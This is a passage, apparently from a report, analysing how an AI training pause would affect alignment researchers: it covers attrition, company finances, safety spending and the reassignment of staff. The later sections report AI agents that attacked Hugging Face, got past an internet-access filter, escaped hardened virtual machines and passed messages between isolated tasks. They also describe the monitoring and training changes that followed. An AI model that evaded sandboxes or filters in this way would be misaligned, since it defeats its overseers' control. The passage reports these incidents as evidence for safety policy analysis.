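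An online tally from September 2025 covered the whole field and separated technical research from policy work. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The technical total was about 620 full-time posts at 68 organisations, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By this estimate, the three companies employ about 14% of technical safety researchers. If their combined 85 posts are replaced with Glass.ai's figure of 373, their share rises to about 41%.

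Both counts leave out people who work on alignment for an employer that doesn't call itself a safety organisation. There seem to be many of them, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers one tracker lists for 2026 involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder. So most alignment researchers probably work somewhere that a pause would not directly restrict. The minority inside the companies matter disproportionately, because they can study the internals of the most capable models.

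### Gaps in research grants

Some of the most careful measurements of researchers leaving come from American biomedicine. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories that depend on the R01, the largest type of research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory applies to renew it. Between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth of renewed grants had a gap of more than 30 days before the new money arrived, and the median such gap was 88 days.

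The team looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed, to avoid confusing the effect of a late payment with the effect of a failed project. They matched university payroll records to tax records and compared staff whose money came late with staff in similar laboratories whose money came on time, before and after the old grant ran out. The main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had a single R01 grant.

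A funding gap raised the chance that someone had no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of these extra leavers had gone abroad. They were around 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most of them seem to have left research altogether. The effect was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points. There was no effect on faculty, who have long contracts with their universities, or on the 13,500 people in laboratories that had more than one R01 grant and could move salaries from one grant to another.

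Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head described a technician who started looking for work when funding became uncertain and had taken another job by the time the money arrived. A brief interruption can therefore cause a lasting loss of staff, at least among those on temporary contracts.

If a pause interrupted pay at the four AI companies and their safety staff reacted like these laboratory workers, three percentage points of the 373 staff would be about 11 people, and 6.1 points about 23. These figures may be too low for the field as a whole. After a gap in a grant, slightly fewer biomedical staff worked in American industry. But an alignment researcher with good programming skills has more ways to earn a living outside the field, and could leave it without ever being out of work.

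The employment records end in 2018, before the American science cuts of 2025 and 2026. They cover gaps in grants that the NIH later renewed, and a scientist whose grant has ended permanently has less reason to wait. Surveys in which scientists say they might leave can't show how many scientists the recent cuts drove out, because many people who consider leaving a country or a career never do. Someone would have to track scientists through payrolls and publications, as Tham and colleagues did.

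### The stem cell limits of 2001

The difference between intending to move and moving is clearer in an older case. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Federal money could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. Research on newer lines remained legal, and states, charities and companies could fund it.

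Many people predicted that US stem cell scientists would leave the country. Aaron Levine of Princeton surveyed these scientists for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his finding that they were significantly more likely to have received job offers in the previous year than biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. The difference was especially marked for overseas offers, according to BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*. But scientists can turn down offers, so these findings don't show how many left.

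A later analysis used the addresses on published papers to trace where stem cell researchers worked from 1998 to 2008, and found that changes in the law had a minor but noticeable effect on where they moved. The research shifted mainly towards American states that supported it, such as California, whose voters approved state funding in 2004. Some researchers went abroad. Roger Pedersen, one of the best known, left the University of California for Britain before the federal policy was in place, and gave political uncertainty as a main reason. The debate before a pause could likewise lead some researchers to leave, even if the pause never came.

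Research output fell much more than the few moves would suggest. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the drop by tracking citations of breakthroughs made from 1998 to 2001 to see where later work built on them. They estimated that American output of this research was 35 to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been, a result that ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, used to argue against cutting federal research budgets. Most researchers had apparently stayed in the country but done less of this work. A count of alignment researchers could miss the same kind of loss, since someone who moves from alignment to making an existing product more reliable may keep the same employer and even job title.

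The shortfall shrank over time. After 2003, researchers at elite American institutions and those who worked with foreign partners drove stem cell research in the United States. In a 2010 draft, Furman, Murray and Stern reported that the policy had less effect in the later years of their sample, and that they saw no long-term decline in papers by American faculty in elite journals or in papers with international collaborators. Well-connected scientists found ways around the limits within a few years. Alignment researchers might do the same if they had other sources of money and models, but a worldwide pause would leave them no foreign partner with a newer model to share.

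Opinion within the two fields also differs. Most stem cell scientists disagreed with the reasons for the 2001 policy. In AI, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People who agree with a restriction are less likely to leave in protest. But this too is a stated opinion, and someone who favours a pause may still take a better-paid job elsewhere when it starts.

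### Losing money and losing permission

The NIH laboratories lost funding for a while, and the stem cell scientists lost one large funder. In both cases the work stayed legal, and anyone else could still pay for it.

Most kinds of pause would affect alignment researchers in roughly this way. They could still lawfully study a model's behaviour, but their employer might have less money to fund the work. The example of the laboratories with several grants is encouraging here. A company could use revenue from its existing models like a second grant, to keep paying its alignment staff without a gap. A small nonprofit that depends on one donor is more like a laboratory with a single R01.

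A pause would ban the work that capabilities researchers do. An engineer who trains larger models could not continue by finding another funder in the same country, because no employer there could legally train them. She could change subject, move to a country without a pause, or wait. The stem cell evidence probably understates how strongly she would be drawn abroad, because California could fund research that the federal government would not, but no state could exempt her from a federal training cap. If the pause were worldwide and well enforced, moving would not help her either.

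Under a strict cap or a treaty like the one MIRI has proposed, alignment researchers whose skills lie mainly in retraining frontier models or in algorithms could lose permission to do that work as well as funding for it. Those who test models from the outside or work on theory could carry on.

The distinction also affects who would leave first. When money runs short, people on temporary contracts leave and senior staff stay, as in the NIH laboratories. A ban on a line of work is likely to most affect the people who are best at it, including senior researchers with offers from abroad. In a pause, the alignment field could therefore lose some of its youngest members, and capabilities research some of its most experienced.

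### Pay, shares and rival employers

Biomedical laboratories also differ from AI companies in what they pay and in what their staff could earn elsewhere. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who have recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. These aren't alignment researchers' salaries, but they suggest how much pay someone might lose by moving from an AI company to a university.

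If only one company paused, its staff could take similar jobs at its rivals. An alignment researcher who did so would still be in the field, although the paused company would have lost her. If all the frontier companies paused together, their capabilities teams would have little reason to recruit, so alignment researchers would have fewer well-paid AI jobs to leave for. A general pause differs in this respect from a late grant, which leaves every other laboratory free to hire the staff of the one that is short of money.

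AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them only after staying for a set time. If a pause lowered the share price, researchers would give up less money by leaving. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $600,000 vesting each year, and a nonprofit offers her $250,000. Leaving would cost her $650,000 a year, or $350,000 if a pause halved the share price.

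If a researcher moves to a nonprofit that does alignment research, the field keeps her, though with less access and computing power. The field would lose more if a fall in her lab's share price sent people into finance or ordinary software work. The shares could also hold their value, as Anthropic's did when it announced a short delay.

High share prices can also make it easier to leave, because researchers with vested shares can afford a lower salary. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that researchers who previously resigned over safety typically left after years in the job, once their shares had vested. A pause that wiped out the value of those shares might keep some people in company jobs they would otherwise have left for a nonprofit.

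Hashim thinks access may tempt people to join AI companies even more than money does, since outsiders can't see the newest models being built. During a pause, the companies would still have models and records that outsiders lack. But no newer models would be coming, so a researcher who joined to see them first would have less reason to stay.

### Resignations while the race continues

The companies have also lost people because they have not paused. The best known is Jacob Coxon, who announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risks in the days after his announcement.

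Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so his departure didn't directly reduce the number of people working on alignment. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about where the pressure would lead. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Similarly, Robert O'Callahan left a Google DeepMind team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

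Joe Benton's case bears more directly on alignment research. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement became news. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to "underinvest in safety". He describes colleagues who feel trapped, believing that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop and that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. He thinks merely holding progress at today's pace could be a win.

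Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic but stayed in the field. He was about to join METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, places him among a growing number of researchers who have left leading companies over safety or governance. He probably gave up some access by leaving Anthropic.

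Six senior safety leaders left OpenAI in two years, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026). The sixth was Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety systems team and left in July. Of those who left earlier, Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic, and Miles Brundage and Steven Adler went on to nonprofit work on AI safety, so all four stayed in or near the field. Leike complained that OpenAI gave its computing power and other resources to product teams. OpenAI has also twice broken up a team set up for alignment, the Superalignment team in 2024 and its successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. It moved Mission Alignment's six members into research and product teams, so alignment research lost some of their time without any of them resigning.

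Other departures had causes that a pause might not remove. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February after describing constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connects his exit with the company's growing commercialisation and its need to raise billions of dollars. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. If a pause stopped a company from selling better models, the company might rely more on advertising, which could drive out people like Hitzig even as the pause kept people like Benton.

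Some researchers who leave are forced out. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, in the same week that David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest at its safety culture. Robinson objected to how the company makes decisions, and the extra time from a pause would help with that only if managers used it differently.

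These cases show that the companies lose safety staff by racing, but not at what rate. Journalists write about people who resign with a warning and seldom about people who leave quietly or decide to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic has no plan yet. If people like him came to believe that their work could not succeed in the time left, a pause might persuade them to stay.

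### Six months and ten years

Few alignment researchers would be likely to leave because of a six-month pause if their employers kept paying them. The grant study found no effect from a funding gap where a laboratory had a second source of money. In laboratories without one, even a gap of a month or two pushed some people out, and the harm lasted for years. A company that froze hiring or ended temporary fellowships for six months would therefore probably lose junior people permanently. It could avoid most of that loss by committing early and credibly to keep paying salaries.

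Six months is also short enough for most capabilities researchers to wait. More might leave if only one company paused, since its rivals would still be hiring, or if staff came to expect a longer pause. Some safety researchers who would have resigned over the pace of development might stay, but a pause of known length may not persuade those who object to the race that will resume afterwards.

Over ten years, ordinary turnover matters more than the initial shock of a pause. If 10% of today's alignment researchers left the field each year for any reason, it would lose about 5% of them in six months and about 65% in ten years. At that rate, keeping a field of 620 people the same size would take about 62 recruits a year. The 10% is an assumption, and there is no good measurement of the true rate.

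New recruits are not scarce at present. Technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, according to the 2025 tally, and training fellowships expect between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, because each can mentor only a few people well. Losing 20 experienced researchers early in a pause could therefore do more damage than losing 60 newcomers. Over ten years some newcomers would become mentors themselves, but six months is too short for that.

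American stem cell research regained ground within a few years of the 2001 limits, which gives some reason to expect that a field could recover within ten years. But those scientists worked in a large, established profession, and most could keep being paid as biologists while they looked for other support. Alignment research has few permanent posts, and much of its recent growth came while companies were competing for talent and people believed dangerous AI was close. A ten-year pause would weaken both reasons to join. Students choosing a career in the fourth or fifth year of the pause would want to know that the jobs would still be there when they finished training, and only an employer with secure funding could promise that.

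## Whether AI companies would keep paying for safety teams

Customers and investors fund the safety researchers at frontier companies, but most of that money goes to computing. Whether a paused company could afford its safety team would depend on how much it still earned and how much of its computing spending it could cut. Even a company that could afford its team would not have to keep paying for it.

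### Sales, investors and computing contracts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). About 80% of it came from usage-based sales (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*), so revenue falls as soon as customers use the models less. These customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic has to pay its computing bills for years (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

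Those bills came to $8.9 billion in the same six months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving paying customers took $2.4 billion of this, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after subtracting the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Its existing models are therefore very profitable, and it spends most of that profit on building new ones. Its operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million.

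OpenAI is much further than Anthropic from covering its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and cites a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI's operating loss, including stock compensation. Anthropic's loss on the same basis was $567 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $35 billion and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would need about $110 billion from other sources. If revenue did stall, it would surely spend less than planned, since fewer customers need fewer chips, but its budget clearly depends on growth.

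These 2026 figures are all unaudited, because auditors normally check annual accounts and the year isn't over. Anthropic's half-year figures are the most reliable, since they come from the prospectus for its share sale, and investors can sue over a false prospectus. The OpenAI figures come from unnamed people and leaked documents.

Investors pay for the spending that AI companies' sales don't cover. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but its own projections later showed the money running out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. It has been struggling to close another $20 billion round and has given investors more time. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November, on top of the $131 billion it already had by the count in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If investors stopped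 putting in new money, OpenAI would run short much sooner than Anthropic.

Funding for safety teams could shrink even without a pause. In the week before Anthropic published its prospectus, some investors cut their estimate of its value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A safety budget that relies on investors is already at some risk, so comparing a pause with uninterrupted growth overstates how much safety funding the pause would remove.

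Computing contracts are harder to adjust than any other part of these budgets. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the chips, according to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That 80% averages about $41 billion a year. Later tallies reach $807 billion, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that some of those agreements are conditional and the final bill could be lower.

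Some contracts are also easier to end than others. Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects this December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, describes an earlier deal with SpaceX that either side could end with 90 days' notice. A company with many contracts like that could cut its bill in about three months.

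Anthropic signed most of these contracts expecting to grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it could cover this year's bills but not the larger ones due under these contracts later. A six-month pause would end before much of the new capacity arrived, but during a pause of several years Anthropic would have to pay the full cost.

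### What the companies disclose about safety spending

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a safety budget in dollars in 2025 or 2026. The closest available figure is for computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, reports that about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out.

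Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls the figures conservative, because it classed computing as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Safety research also tends to need less computing than large training runs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), so its share of the chips may understate its share of the effort. But Anthropic chose both the week and the method, and one week can't show a trend.

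If that week was typical, a rough estimate for the half-year is 6% of $5.9 billion, or about $350 million. The 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted, at an assumed cost of $1 million each a year, would add about $60 million, bringing the total to about $410 million, or 2.5% of revenue. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much. Even at twice as much, closing every safety team would save Anthropic less than $2 billion a year, which would do little to fill a gap of tens of billions.

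### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once made a much larger commitment. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which had those four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of a fixed amount of computing power. If a company's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved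 the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

OpenAI was growing fast at the time. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The worry that a pause would shrink safety budgets assumes that growth funds them, but OpenAI did not provide what it had promised even as it grew.

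The team lacked chips more than money, and a pause might have freed some by stopping the large training runs that competed for them. But customers might have used the freed chips instead. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, so if it paused, it could probably sell much of the computing power it stopped using for training.

The promise was also hard to enforce because it had no yearly schedule and nobody outside OpenAI could check how much the team had received. Anthropic has promised no minimum, but it says it will publish its measurements regularly, so outsiders should at least be able to see whether the 6% falls.

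### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical AI company earns $60 billion a year from customers. It spends $30 billion on serving them, $10 billion on staff and overhead, and $35 billion on research computing, of which $2 billion is for safety. Its spending totals $75 billion, and investors cover the $15 billion gap.

Now suppose a pause stops all the company's capabilities research, revenue stays at 60 and investors put in nothing more. If the company can cancel its research computing contracts, it drops the 33 it was spending on capabilities and keeps the 2 for safety. Its costs fall to 42, leaving 18, so it could multiply its safety computing several times without new funding.

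If the company can't cancel 25 of the 35 it spends on research chips, it still has to pay 65: 30 for serving customers, 10 for staff and overhead, and 25 for the chips. That is 5 more than its revenue of 60. If revenue also falls by 30%, to 42, the company breaks even if it can cancel its chip contracts and is 23 short if it can't.

| | Research contracts can be cancelled | 25 of research computing cannot be cancelled |
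|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at 60 | 18 left over | 5 short |
| Revenue falls to 42 | Breaks even | 23 short |

The cost of serving customers stays at 30 in every cell, as it would if the company had cut its prices to keep them. If customers left instead, and the company could also cut its serving costs by 30%, it would have 9 left over in the bottom left cell and be 14 short in the bottom right.

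In every version, the computing contracts determine whether the company runs short. They make a difference of 23, compared with 18 at most for the fall in revenue and 2 for the safety computing. A company's computing contracts are therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a pause would threaten its safety team.

Chip contracts that can't be cancelled also change what a manager would cut. The company has to pay for the safety team's chips anyway, so stopping the team's experiments saves no money unless a customer wants those chips, while laying off the researchers saves their salaries. The company could end up with plenty of idle chips and too few people to use them, whereas Leike complained of having too little computing power.

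The company could try to rent out its spare computing power. In the top right cell, it spends 23 on research computing that it can't use for capabilities work and doesn't need for its current safety work. Earning back 22 cents of each of those dollars would close the gap of 5. This would be easier if the company paused alone, because if its rivals paused too, they would all have chips to rent out at once. The Information was already reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates in early December.

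Savings matter too, because the company would keep them even if investors stopped providing new money. With 100 in reserve, it could cover an annual shortfall of 5 for 20 years, but a shortfall of 23 for just over four. It would survive a six-month pause in any of these cases. In the worst case, a ten-year pause would bankrupt it unless it renegotiated its contracts or closed large parts of the business.

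Serving customers takes half of the hypothetical company's revenue, but it took 57% of OpenAI's in 2025 ($7.5 billion of $13.07 billion) and about 15% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore lose a far larger share of its revenue before sales no longer covered the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic's computing commitments are much larger relative to its current sales.

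### Which teams went first in 2022 and 2023

A company that ran short of money would have to choose what to cut, as large technology firms did when they laid off staff in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, less than 5% of its workforce. According to the newsletter Platformer, these included its entire ethics and society team, which advised designers on the harm AI products might do. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI, and said it was still investing in the area. It was also putting billions of dollars into OpenAI that January, so it could have afforded to keep the team.

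Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, two months before it laid off 11,000 staff. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company and cut about half its workforce.

Twitter's trust-and-safety department, which deals with abuse and illegal content, did better at first. Its head said it lost about 15% of its staff in those November layoffs. Australia's online safety regulator later obtained company figures showing that the staff, including contractors, had shrunk by 30% by May 2023, from 4,062 people to 2,849. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55. It is easier to do without engineers who build better tools for next year, at least for a while, than without moderators who handle daily complaints, because advertisers and regulators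 notice if nobody answers those complaints.

If AI companies behaved similarly, they would keep the staff who block misuse and monitor agents, because customers and regulators depend on that work. They would be more likely to cut people studying how to align models that don't exist yet, and a pause would make that research look even less urgent to managers trying to save money. Total safety headcount could then stay fairly stable while long-term alignment research shrank.

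The comparison has limits. The ethics teams mostly advised on products, whereas many alignment researchers also make models easier to use and sell. Twitter had a new owner and heavy debts. Reporters look for closures, and nobody seems to have counted the similar teams that survived. The cuts show that companies sometimes drop small safety teams even when the savings are trivial, but not how often.

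### Reasons the money might continue

A pause would reduce AI companies' costs as well as their income. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and spent $19.2 billion on research and development. Without that spending it would have lost about $1.7 billion, but it would have had no researchers, including safety staff. In February OpenAI forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A pause would save only the money that companies haven't already committed. Over half of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main computing suppliers, and how much of that a pause could save would depend on the terms of their contracts.

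Existing models would also keep earning under most kinds of pause. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, described to Nautilus a ten-year halt designed to allow this, in which factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones. But 80,000 Hours warns that a company that holds back alone loses customers and investors to rivals with better models. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by 45% after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz partly blames the slowdown on its models, which had looked somewhat weaker than OpenAI's for a few months. A company that released nothing for a year while its rivals carried on could well lose the 30% of revenue in the illustrative budget.

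If all the frontier companies paused together, none could win customers with a better model. They would probably compete on price instead, and cheaper models from developers outside the pause would gradually catch up. Revenue might hold for a year or two and then decline, which is another reason to expect safety budgets to be more secure in a short pause than in a long one.

Safety work could also become more valuable to the companies. Amodei already argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If a regulator let a company resume training only after it had shown that its models were safe, the company would need alignment research to start growing again. Suppose resuming were worth $10 billion a year, and spending an extra $2 billion on safety would let the company resume a year sooner. It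 would come out $8 billion ahead, whatever its managers thought about the risks of AI.

This incentive depends on how the pause ends. If the pause runs to a fixed date, or for decades under a treaty, safety research can't end it sooner. If everyone may resume once any company has solved the problem, each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research. If companies must pass a test to resume, they would favour research that helps them pass, a weakness the AI Futures Project also sees in risk caps.

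Without such a test, safety research competes with sales for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator choosing whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it only from customers, with the most in the early years, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions and from 25% to 14% under milder ones. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, but on these numbers giving up some sales for safety looks well worth it for society. A company has less reason to do so, because it loses all the revenue from those sales and gets only a small part of the benefit.

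Anthropic's owners have more freedom than most to accept that cost. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' money against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside shareholders couldn't force them to close a safety team to save money. But that structure doesn't require the founders to keep one, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would pay for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves, and most pauses would stop work on self-improving models.

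## Whether paused staff and computing power can be moved to alignment

A paused company that can still pay its bills has to find new work for the people and chips it was using to build more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work twice in 2026, which gives some idea of what companies do in that position. They put a lot of the effort into security, which limits what a model can reach and who can steal it, and into monitoring, which catches bad behaviour as it happens. They also put some into alignment research, but it is hard to tell how much.

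### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company began its first pause because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early tests suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. In the meantime, staff did smaller runs and checked how the models behaved. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed these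 jobs one at a time. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that many Astra jobs were still waiting for a secure environment in mid-August.

That last restriction probably interrupted alignment research too, because studying how agents misbehave requires agents that can run code. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to secure environments, so alignment researchers may have lost less time than their colleagues. But a halt meant to make AI safer could still leave them waiting for somewhere to run their experiments.

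OpenAI put much of its effort into building those environments, which it said took substantial engineering and delayed frontier research. It also expanded its monitoring. Small programs now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a monitored job uses, so it would take up some of the chips that a pause frees.

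Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was increasing its investment in alignment and changing its reinforcement learning to discourage deception and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). According to the summary of Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people or chips it shifted.

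The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training, so the pause probably lasted about four weeks, though some work may have restarted sooner.

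By then OpenAI had rebuilt its training environment so that models being trained had no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models then tried to break out, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. This testing used a lot of computing power. It is a clear case of a company moving chips to safety work during a pause, although the work was security testing.

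OpenAI also began asking for more evidence about alignment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was checking during training how reliably monitors could detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and studying what makes this easier or harder. That is alignment research, and close to the Astra experiment described at the start. But reviewing safety documentation also takes time away from alignment research, because the people best able to judge the evidence are experienced alignment researchers.

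### Anthropic's pauses in the summer and in November

Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents with its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved its model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. Other training could continue, so this pause probably freed few people or chips.

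The second pause is Anthropic's delay of its next model's pretraining from November to January. In a passage from his second essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. He has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

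Anthropic has given more detail than OpenAI about where its people went. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Together these moves involve at least as many people as the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in March.

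Amodei's figures cover four kinds of work and don't show how many people went to each, so they don't establish that alignment research doubled. Much of the work Anthropic describes is security, including fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and beginning to replace outside software with its own. The company also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy rather than alignment research. If a quarter of roughly 125 people went to alignment, it would gain about 31, which would still be a large increase for a company that had about 40 technical safety researchers in the September 2025 tally.

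Some alignment work is close to what paused staff did before. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and the people who built them are well placed to fix them. Before using a major new algorithm in training, Anthropic also now assesses whether it would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

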